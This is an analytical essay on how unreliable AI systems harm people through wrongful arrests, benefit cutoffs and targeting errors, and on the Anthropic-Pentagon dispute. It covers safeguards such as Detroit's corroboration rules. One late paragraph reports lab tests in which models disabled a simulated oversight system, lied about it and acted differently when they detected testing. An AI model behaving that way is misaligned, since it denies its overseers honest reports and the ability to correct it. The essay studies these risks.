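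Real refusals are seldom independent, and one is often not enough to stop a ruler. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. The government jailed him, and other commanders carried out the order. Refusal stops a ruler only if enough people refuse or if the first refusals encourage others to refuse, as they seem to have done in Moscow.

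This argument assumes that the systems work. A robot that regularly jams or attacks its own side needs technicians and supervisors, each of whom can refuse to cooperate. As reliability improves, a ruler needs fewer of these people. No government has an army of robots that reliable today, so the argument is a forecast, unlike the evidence about wrongful arrests. It also assumes that the machines would obey. A model trained to reject unlawful orders could also refuse, but whoever controls its training could retrain it to obey.

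### Why did Anthropic refuse the Pentagon?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, contains both kinds of argument. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. On 26 February 2026, the company's chief executive refused two uses in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He said that today's most capable models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. He objected to mass surveillance of Americans mostly because AI would be good at it. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life.

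Improving a model's reliability makes a weapon that uses it more acceptable, but it also makes surveillance more practical. Suppose a model's error rate on each judgement falls from one in ten to one in a thousand. A weapon that uses it will misidentify a hundredth as many targets, which weakens the objection that it is unreliable. But if the same model builds a profile by linking 20 records to the right person, the chance that the whole profile is correct rises from about 12% (0.9 to the power of 20) to 98%.

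Amodei seems to accept this for weapons. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and that Anthropic had offered to help make the technology more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. For surveillance, he thought the law had not kept up with what AI can do, and a better model makes that gap more serious.

The two objections overlap a little. The US District Court for the Northern District of California says in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* that Anthropic also feared Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a worry about reliability. Amodei says in his statement that autonomous weapons can't be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops do, and that they need oversight and guardrails that don't exist yet. PTI's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat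 to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) describes the company's proposed contract terms as keeping a person in the "kill chain", the series of decisions before a lethal strike. If critical judgement includes refusing an illegal order, a weapon that never mistook its target would still lack some of the judgement soldiers have. Anyone who opposes autonomous weapons for this reason should say so openly, because an objection based only on accuracy will no longer apply once the weapons are accurate enough.

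### The Pentagon's reply

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands* (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026). The department objected to a company dictating terms on operational decisions. This objection is serious because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company.

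The two sides may have disagreed about what the law forbids. If the uses were already illegal or unwanted, the Pentagon would seem to lose little by agreeing to ban them in the contract. But buying commercial records, Amodei's example, is legal now, so a promise to obey the law would not rule it out. A contract that allowed every lawful use would leave Congress and the courts to decide what to forbid, as the Pentagon thought they should.

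The Pentagon also raised reliability in a memo justifying its later action against Anthropic, in which under secretary Emil Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The California court found no evidence that it could. Once a model is on the military's systems, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see how people use it, and Anthropic's usage policy is only a contractual promise. But the company trains the models, and training affects what they refuse to do. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this.

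The same refusal can be a failure or a safeguard. Soldiers may die if a commander's model stops in the middle of a lawful operation, but peaceful protesters would want the model to stop if it were ordered to attack them. Refusing makes the model less reliable in both cases if reliability means doing what its user wants. To judge whether the refusal was an error, someone first has to decide whether the order was legitimate.

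### Where the dispute stands

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the company was a "supply chain risk". That label lets the government exclude a supplier that might sabotage or subvert its systems. Anthropic challenged it in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

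The courts disagreed. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. A month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority took the Pentagon's reliability argument seriously, citing the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority also thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to block work the contract allowed.

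Two of the judges had expressed concern about unpredictable models at a hearing in May. One, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description also fits rival models. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its only remaining reason to single out Anthropic was distrust of the company.

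The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

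In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relays in Korean a BBC report that the department had stopped using Claude by 5 October, about two months later than planned because so many systems, including Maven, contained it. The department has expanded its work with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's refusal therefore keeps Claude out of these uses, but whether the military adopts them now depends on its own choices, the law and the terms its other suppliers accepted.

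### Comparing aims and reliability

Whether reliability makes a system more or less dangerous depends largely on whether the state's aim is legitimate. An aim is legitimate here if the state would be right to act against the people it is looking for, such as bank thieves, and illegitimate if it should leave them alone, as with people who attended a peaceful protest.

| | Unreliable system | Reliable system |
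|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Innocent people go to jail or lose their income, while some of the guilty escape | Few innocent people suffer, unless the state screens far more people or the penalty is excessive |
| Illegitimate aim | Many bystanders suffer and some dissidents escape; control is weaker unless fear or pretext makes up for it | Few bystanders suffer, but the state finds most dissidents and others stop resisting |

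In the top row, the unreliable system is usually worse. The Dutch childcare rule is an exception because the aim was legitimate but the penalty was excessive. In the bottom row, which system is worse depends on how one weighs the bystanders against the dissidents and everyone else who loses the freedom to oppose the government. Someone who counts only punishments may still prefer the reliable system.

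A city that is buying cameras doesn't know which row it will end up in. Suppose an unreliable system would do 10 units more harm than a reliable one if the aim is legitimate, and the reliable system would do 90 units more if the aim is illegitimate. If p is the chance that the aim is or becomes illegitimate, the reliable system is the greater danger when 90p is more than 10(1 − p), that is, when p is above 10%.

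The units are invented, and nobody can measure the harm of a silenced opposition precisely enough to replace them. If the reliable system did only 10 units more harm in the bad case, p would have to be above 50%. The calculation assumes that the city buys one system or the other, when it could buy neither. But the calculation shows that someone who agrees that false matches are the main harm today can still oppose a more accurate system without expecting the government to turn bad. With the first set of numbers, a one in five chance would be enough. Cameras and face databases can outlast the government that bought them, so p has to cover later governments too.

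## Do arguments about highly capable AI neglect these harms?

Many AI safety researchers study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They worry that such a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or that people could lose control of it. Some fear this could end in human extinction, which they call an existential risk. Critics say this concern about future machines neglects people like Angela Lipps and the parents whose Child Benefit HMRC stopped.

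The charge of neglect could mean that stories about extinction draw attention and money away from present errors. It could mean that new laws apply to the largest models and miss the simple systems that already hurt people. Or it could mean that AI safety researchers have abandoned an older, stricter method of showing that a machine is safe. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because any one of them could be right without the others.

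### Who makes the charge

Raji and colleagues argued in 2022 that many people who warn about AI assume, like the people who sell it, that it works. Fairness research, for example, often asks how much accuracy a company must give up to treat groups equally, which presumes the system was accurate to begin with. They also cited a review of AI ethics guidelines, few of which acknowledged that a system might not work as advertised.

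"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" called the fear of losing control of a very intelligent machine "extremely premature", because AI has to work before it can work too well. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2022, because frontier models do a great deal of skilled work. It also treats working as all or nothing, when a model could be good enough at biology to help a terrorist and still be bad at telling a school from a barracks.

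Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make the more specific accusation that AI companies and safety organisations have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering and changed its meaning, which they call "safety revisionism". They argue that this helps unproven models get into military use, with talk of existential risk and an arms race with China as the excuse. They predict that the damage will spread, because military standards influence civilian ones, including those for policing and borders, but they give no example of weaker military AI standards having reached a police force.

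### Do stories about extinction crowd out present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of one newspaper to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious these would be.

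Headlines about existential risk strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not weaken people's belief that AI could cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could be due to chance. People also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

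One result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The larger third experiment showed no such drop. So a few alarming headlines probably don't make the public care less about present harms.

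The experiments reveal much less about governments. Someone answering a survey can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but money a minister spends on one can't be spent on the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the finding leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented. The present harms that worried people in the experiments were also things like bias, misinformation and job losses, not wrongful arrests or mistaken air strikes.

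Policy documents are a rough guide to what governments and their advisers pay attention to. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), which governments commissioned after a summit in Britain, has about two pages on products that don't work as people expect, two on bias and three on loss of control. It also reprinted Raji and colleagues' table of failures, and Raji was one of its writers. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, has five pages on reliability and eight on loss of control. The balance between those two subjects has hardly changed, but bias no longer has a section because the report was narrowed to "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". The British government made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on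 bias.

Page counts are a crude measure, but these suggest that attention to discrimination has fallen more than attention to reliability. Not every official body has moved in this direction. The House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

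A better test would compare what governments spend on testing frontier models with what they spend on checking the software their own police and benefits offices use. Even a large gap wouldn't prove that the first had taken money from the second. Michigan and Australia built their faulty benefit systems before 2016, when few politicians had heard of existential risk from AI, so those governments neglected the errors without being distracted by that risk.

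### Rules triggered by computing power

Lawmakers who want to regulate frontier models have mostly identified them by the amount of computing used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (simple calculations such as additions). California's frontier-model law, SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26. The amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can estimate that amount before there is a finished model to test.

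A face matcher doesn't come close to either threshold. Suppose a company trains one on 50 million photos, goes through the set 20 times and uses 10^11 operations per photo each time. The training would take 10^20 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold and a millionth of the Californian one. HMRC's data matching involved no training, so its total would be zero, although it led HMRC to stop payments to thousands of eligible families.

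SB 53 also defines the harm it aims to prevent in a way that excludes these cases. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing something such as helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. Robodebt unlawfully claimed more than US$1 billion, but it did so over several years and used simple arithmetic, not a frontier model.

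A compute threshold is therefore a very poor way to find dangerous state systems, but that doesn't make it a bad rule, because lawmakers wrote it for a different problem. Relying on it neglects these harms only if no other rule covers the systems it misses.

### Europe's second tier

The EU's AI Act also puts some systems in a high-risk tier because of what people use them for, whatever their size. This tier covers policing and decisions about public benefits, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists other fields such as biometrics and migration. The Act also bans some uses, including predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime. Those bans took effect in February 2025, six months before any of the duties on general-purpose models. So some of the first AI rules to apply in the EU dealt with the state's use of force against people a system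 had picked out.

The rules for the high-risk tier were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment passed in July postponed those for policing and benefits until 2 December 2027. The European Commission still gained the power on 2 August to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which require developers of the most advanced models to address risks such as loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

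Systems already in use by then have even longer to comply. Those intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 unless someone significantly changes their design, according to the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. A welfare office that started using a fraud model in November 2027 could run it for almost three years before it had to comply.

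The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the changes to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. It states that they don't reduce the level of protection, which is hard to accept for anyone a system flags in the meantime. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated by its research service in October 2026, confirms that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By that October they had published one standard, on quality management.

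But general-purpose models have no such standards either. The Commission hasn't yet asked for any, and directs developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. The lack of standards delayed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models. Critics could reasonably see this as proof that the EU takes the risks from general-purpose models more seriously. The number of parties may also explain the difference, since the Commission can negotiate a code much more easily with the few companies that build the largest models than with every public office and supplier in the high-risk tier.

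Some gaps will remain after 2030. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover Maven or Lavender even if a European army used them. A fixed data-matching rule like HMRC's probably wouldn't count as AI under the Act.

### What "safe" meant to engineers

The complaint about methods depends on what safety engineers did before AI. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and then on nuclear power. In Starr's division of work, engineers estimate how often a machine will fail and whom it will hurt, and society, through its elected representatives, decides how much of that harm to accept. For nuclear power he proposed a limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life.

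Engineers then have to show that the machine meets the limit, often by using Safety Integrity Levels, which specify how often a protective device may fail when it is needed. A device at the lowest level may fail between 1% and 10% of the time, and one at the highest level no more than 0.01%. These levels are for devices such as emergency shutdown systems, but a person who checks a computer's flags does a similar job. The untrained people who reviewed false face matches had miss rates ranging from 8.5%, which would just meet the lowest level, to 21%, which would meet none.

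A safety case brings the evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. Regulators often require one before they approve a system. A safety case could have changed how HMRC judged its pilot. Nearly 40% of the people who lost their payments in the pilot turned out to be eligible. If HMRC had set a limit of 10% in advance, the scheme would have failed by a wide margin before it reached the other 6.7 million families. HMRC had no limit and counted the pilot as a success.

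Starr also thought that people object more to one person losing a year than to 365 people losing a day each. On that view, Lipps's 163 days in jail were worse than 163 people each spending a day there, although the total number of days is the same.

Khlaaf and Myers West say that frontier AI companies have lost most of this. In early 2025, Google DeepMind's framework used a safety case to help set a target, but a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target someone else has set. Other companies and researchers promised that models would not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a number or defining the phrase. The companies also test models on general tasks, whereas aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions. Worst of all, in their view, the companies choose for themselves how much risk everyone else should bear.

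They are right about who should choose, and the National Research Council reached the same conclusion about lie detectors for the same reason. Their method is harder to apply to loss of control because nobody has a record of past cases to calculate a failure rate from, so a company that promised a risk below one in 10,000 would be making the number up. But police searches, benefit checks and target lists produce thousands of results that someone can check, so this older method suits them well.

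Khlaaf and Myers West also reject human performance as a standard for AI, partly because machines fail in different and less predictable ways. This goes too far for the cases here. Amsterdam dropped its welfare model partly because it was no better than the city's caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Before buying a system, an agency should find out both whether its harm would stay within a set limit and how it compares with people doing the same work.

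### What do current safety documents cover?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does discuss unreliable systems. It says that general-purpose AI has become more reliable, but that no combination of methods yet makes it reliable enough for critical uses. It also covers automation bias and loss of skill, citing a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours on their own after three months of working with AI. But the examples in its reliability section come from fields such as medicine, law and software, and none involves police, welfare offices or armies, where the people a system misjudges have the least power to object.

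Companies' own safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, are narrower. According to the report, 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. OpenAI's April 2025 version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It focuses on harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither the Minab school nor Robodebt would meet that standard.

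The companies deal with such harms mainly in their usage policies, which customers agree to follow. In October 2025 OpenAI's policy barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as law enforcement, migration and essential government services without human review. HMRC would have met this requirement, because a member of staff made every decision to suspend a payment. A promise of human review is a much weaker safeguard than a limit on how many innocent people the reviewers may wrongly penalise.

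Khlaaf and Myers West's accusation that safety-minded companies use existential risk to push unreliable models into war also needs some qualification. Less than a year after they published it, Anthropic lost its Pentagon business partly because it said its models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. But its model was already helping to summarise documents for American targeting staff.

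### Division of labour and larger stakes

Researchers who study frontier risks can reply that nobody has to work on everything. The 2026 report says its scope was narrowed to complement other efforts, including a United Nations scientific panel on AI that looks at broader harms. This is a good defence as long as somebody is working on the other problems. Auditors and courts scrutinise the use of AI in welfare, however slowly, but its use in war gets much less scrutiny because the AI Act excludes it and armies keep their own investigations secret.

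The other main defence is that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. *Big bang, low bar* makes this argument in reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. If there were a one in 10,000 chance that AI would kill all eight billion people alive, the expected loss would be 800,000 lives, far more than all the harm in the cases described so far. Nobody can calculate the actual chance, but anyone who dismisses the risk has to be very sure that it is below one in 10,000.

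This is a strong reply to *Nature*, but it doesn't settle where additional money should go. That depends on how much harm the money would prevent, and some present harms are very cheap to prevent. HMRC could have written to parents before it stopped their payments, and Centcom could have checked its targets against a public map. A government that takes extinction seriously can still pay for both measures, and neither would take researchers away from frontier models.

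The two concerns also share some tools. One is calibration. A calibrated system is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Researchers want frontier models to be calibrated so that people know when to distrust them, and the Florida officer who received a "93% match" needed calibration too. Another tool is the "reliance drill", which the 2026 report mentions as a way for organisations to monitor whether staff depend too much on AI. A benefits office could slip known false flags into a caseworker's pile and count how many she catches. This would measure c, the share of false flags that checks catch, a figure that almost no agency has published.

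*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from today's AI can make other existential risks worse. A false warning that led two nuclear powers to the edge of war would be an obvious example. It is harder to see how wrongly stopping someone's benefit payments could contribute to extinction, but that person should get help whether or not it does.

### AI as normal technology

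Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the choice between these camps in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve fast. They doubt that a superintelligent machine will suddenly take control, but they take accidents, misuse and the concentration of power seriously, and they want governments to prepare for a range of futures. Both also contributed to the 2026 safety report, so the camps are less separate than they appear in the argument.

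They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is what people allow it to do. However clever a model is, it can't empty a bank account that nobody has connected it to. Limited access, monitoring and a way to stop the system can therefore protect people from both a stupid model and a brilliant one with bad aims. This is close to Marcus's point about the fool with the nuclear codes.

"AI as Normal Technology" makes two arguments that fit coercive settings poorly. The first is that markets will punish unsafe products, as they have with self-driving cars, where companies with bad safety records have lost out. A person whom the police flag can't take their business elsewhere, so the pressure for safety has to come from courts, auditors and voters. The second is that organisations will adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. That has largely been true of software that predicts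 crime or fraud, much of which still uses simple statistics that are decades old. But American forces were using language models in a war less than four years after ChatGPT came out.

### When the frontier model is the unreliable part

Once states use frontier models in this way, the same system can be dangerous both because it is capable and because it is unreliable. The chatbot that falsely reported nuclear parts on a Chinese-flagged ship was presumably far more capable than any face matcher.

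Khlaaf and Myers West describe a similar problem in Gaza, where the Israeli military has used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations. These models are weaker in Arabic than in English, and a mistranslated sentence can become evidence against the person who spoke it. Other software may then treat that evidence as fact. If transcription, translation and a final judgement about the speaker were each right 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time. An officer who saw only the final judgement could not tell which step had failed.

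A very general model is also harder to test than a simple one. A laboratory can measure a station camera's false positive rate because the camera has one job. A chatbot may both summarise reports and assess ships' cargo, and its score on the first task is weak evidence of how well it will do the second. Bengio's interim report noted that this makes general-purpose tools harder to vet. It gave the example of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, though later analysis put the result much lower. Some lawyers relied on the model and got into serious trouble over incorrect citations.

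Even loss of control can be a functionality failure in the sense used here, since a model that works against its users isn't doing what they believe it does. In laboratory tests that the 2026 report describes, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. The report adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A face matcher does worse in a police station than in the laboratory because the photos are worse. A frontier model might do worse in real use because it behaves differently when it detects a test, and better inputs wouldn't fix that. An army that wants to know how often a model misreports intelligence would have to test it without the model detecting the test, which researchers on loss of control are already trying to do.

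## Which safeguards work, and is better accuracy enough?

Testing a model before relying on it is one way a state can prevent errors from hurting people. The earlier formula for the number of innocent people coerced, W = N(1 − b)f(1 − c), shows where other safeguards can act. Better software or a stricter threshold lowers f, the false positive rate. Checks on each flag raise c, the share of false flags caught in time, and limits on use lower N, the number of people screened. Compensation and quick appeals reduce the harm from each mistake without changing any of these numbers.

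### Tests, thresholds and the power to say no

A useful test takes place in the conditions where the agency will use the system and includes enough innocent people to reveal rare mistakes. Suppose a police force will accept a false positive rate of at most 0.1%. If the system checks 3,000 innocent people and flags none of them, the force can be about 95% confident that the rate is below the limit, because a system right at the limit would check 3,000 people without a false flag only about 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, the force would need to test 30,000 innocent people with no false flags. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a test on n people produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

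The same rule helps explain how HMRC's pilot could miss the problem in Northern Ireland. Even if the travel data had wrongly flagged none of the roughly 140 claimants there, the true rate of wrong flags could have been about 2%, twice the rate across the whole pilot. A test has to include extra people from a small group in order to protect that group.

The agency also has to choose a threshold, which should depend on what happens to the people it flags. Suppose wrongly accusing someone does k times as much harm as correctly catching someone does good. If a flag has a probability p of being right, acting on it is worthwhile only if p > k(1 − p), or p > k/(k + 1). If the agency only sends a polite letter, k might be 1, and the flag has to be right more than half the time. If police make an arrest, k might be 9, and the flag has to be right more than 90% of the time. In the fraud example, meeting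 the 90% threshold requires a false positive rate of about 0.01%.

Police and their suppliers may choose a much looser threshold. *Key Facts About Face Recognition for Policymaking*, a 2021 analysis by the American watchdog group POGO, describes a system Amazon developed with police that always returned the five closest faces, however poor the match. Amazon promoted it by pointing out that police were "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads".

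A test protects people only if someone can act on a bad result. Amsterdam stopped its welfare model after a disappointing trial, although it had already paid for the work and could have continued. Other agencies may find it harder to stop, especially if the manager who bought the system also judges the test. An outside body could set a maximum error rate in writing before the test and refuse permission to use the system if it exceeds that rate.

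### What Detroit police must do before an arrest

The most detailed American rules on corroboration came from a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested over a 2018 shop theft. Face recognition software had returned his photo as a possible match. An employee who had not been in the shop during the theft then picked him from six photos. White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reports that in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to change how its police use the technology. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

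According to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024), detectives may not put someone in a lineup based on a facial recognition match alone. They also need independent, reliable evidence that links the person to the crime. A match followed by a lineup identification can never justify applying for a warrant. The detective must document other investigative steps that established probable cause, and two supervisors must approve the application.

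The agreement also changes the lineup. Police can't use the same photo that the software found or tell the witness about the match. They must show the photos one at a time, so that the witness doesn't just choose whoever looks most like the culprit, and they must record how confident the witness is.

Whoever runs a search must fill in a form about the image's quality and any other database photos of the candidate that the search missed. If the database holds six photos of a man and the software returns only one, the match may be due more to that photo's lighting or angle than to the man's face.

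Earlier figures show how much the corroboration rule could matter. Suppose the top candidate in a search has a 45% chance of being the culprit. If a witness picks him from a lineup, but would be almost as likely to pick him if he were an innocent lookalike, the odds are multiplied by only 1.2 and the chance rises to about 50%. Suppose detectives instead look for independent evidence, such as phone records that place him near the crime, and find it for 80% of guilty candidates and 5% of innocent ones. Finding it multiplies the odds by 16 and raises the chance from 45% to about 93%.

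Under these rules, police should never have put Robert Dillon in a lineup, because nothing except the match connected him to the McDonald's. Angela Lipps's case is less clear because the Fargo detective relied on his own comparison of photos, which the ACLU's summary doesn't specifically exclude. He was looking at the same resemblance the software had found, but a careless supervisor might count his comparison as independent evidence.

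Weaker rules have a poor record. Detroit had told officers since 2019 that a match was only a lead and could never be the sole basis for an arrest, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. Officers still arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023. The ACLU of Maryland says police had received such a warning in most of the known wrongful arrests. Orlando's policy also says a match is not probable cause. Right on Crime, a conservative criminal justice group, quotes that policy in its account of a man named Burgess. Officers found him with Florida's FACES system, using a decades-old mugshot, and put him in a lineup. A hotel employee picked him out, and prosecutors later dropped the case. As in Dillon's case, officers could treat the lineup as the extra evidence they needed.

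### Did the Detroit rules reduce wrongful arrests?

No before-and-after count of wrongful arrests appears to exist for Detroit or any other police force, but Detroit publishes how often its officers search. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025), and the others come from BridgeDetroit.

| Year | Searches | Share with a possible match or lead |
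|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | 60% |
| 2023 | 102 | 39% |
| 2024 | 27 | 56% |
| 2025 | 9 | 11% |

The decline in searches must have started before August 2024, when the department adopted the policy it credits for the drop, following the settlement. At the 2023 rate, officers would have run about 60 searches in the first seven months of 2024, but they ran only 27 all year. The police chief had already announced stricter rules in August 2023, after Woodruff said police had wrongly charged her, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

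With 91% fewer searches than in 2023, Detroit should have fewer wrongful arrests even if its detectives are no more careful than before. So rules meant to raise c may have had much of their effect by lowering N. Perhaps detectives stopped asking for searches once they knew they would need other evidence anyway.

Known cases are too rare to show whether the safeguards work. At least three people sued Detroit over misidentifications in the seven years between its purchase of the software and the settlement. At that rate, there would still be about a 40% chance of no such cases in two years. The police don't keep figures on how many searches lead to arrests. By spring 2026 they had finished the audit of old warrants under the settlement, but they did not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings.

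The downsides of the rules are just as hard to measure. In Florence, Kentucky, where a detective's use of a match led to Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit, police arrested people in four cases without independent corroboration, according to a Washington Post investigation in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports on AI failures. One of those people pleaded guilty. A stricter rule might have delayed or prevented that arrest too.

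### Warning claimants and checking targets

A benefits office can often check a flag by asking the claimant. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer people on welfare a hearing before it stops their payments, because a family with no other income may be unable to live while it waits for an appeal. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court let the government stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing. It told judges to weigh what the person could lose, how likely a mistake is, how much another procedure would help, and what it would cost the government.

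HMRC's first rollout would look bad on that test, although British law doesn't use it. Child Benefit for one child was worth about £113 a month. Paying another month on all 9,010 claims that HMRC eventually judged ineligible would have cost about £1 million, or somewhat more because some families have several children. The rollout saved £60 million. HMRC now gives claimants a month's warning, so they can correct a mistake while still being paid.

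People in a building that an army has mistaken for a barracks can't send in documents to correct the error, so the attacker has to do the checking. Commanders could set a minimum time for checking each target and strike only as many targets as reviewers can check at that pace. If a proper check takes half an hour, 20 reviewers working 12-hour shifts can check 480 targets a day, however many the software proposes. If Maven's new checks save time, the limit would also stop commanders from using that time to strike more targets.

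Giving reviewers more time raises c only if they examine evidence the software hasn't already used. An Israeli officer who spent half an hour studying Lavender's score would learn little more than one who spent 20 seconds on it. To learn more, he would need to listen to a call or read a report that had not gone into the score.

### Disclosure, compensation and counting errors

A defendant can't challenge a face search he doesn't know about. The Washington Post found that police had arrested hundreds of Americans after face recognition connected them to a crime, and that many never knew it had been used, according to the AI Incident Database. A settlement now requires Detroit's police to give prosecutors the search forms in any case that leads to charges. It also requires police and prosecutors to tell defence lawyers when they used face recognition as evidence, according to Michigan Public's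 *It didn't make sense at all* (2024).

Disclosure comes too late to prevent an arrest, but it can shorten the time an innocent person spends in jail. It might also lead courts to examine the technology more closely. The MacArthur Foundation, summarising a report from Georgetown Law, says courts have failed to apply the limits they normally place on forensic methods. If prosecutors present only the witness who picked out the suspect, the jury may never hear how police found him.

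Compensation repairs some of the damage and gives agencies a reason to be careful. Suppose a city paid $300,000 for every wrongful arrest, and one in every hundred arrests after a match was wrong. Each arrest after a match would then cost the city $3,000 on average, enough to pay a detective for several days of checking. But many victims never sue, and the money usually comes years later from the city or its insurer, not from the detective. HMRC's average payment of about £63 would hardly change how a department behaves.

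Public error counts could pressure agencies much sooner. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) gives the number of searches and leads, the crimes involved, and the race and gender of the people in the photos. The report for the second week of April lists no policy violations so far that year. But officers can follow the policy and still have the wrong person, and the report doesn't count wrong leads or arrests. If Detroit also published how many leads detectives investigated, how many they ruled out and how many arrests prosecutors later dropped, the public could begin to estimate c.

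### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. The Act sets no maximum false positive rate. A police force will be able to see the supplier's claimed accuracy, but this may be a poor guide to how the system performs on the force's own cameras.

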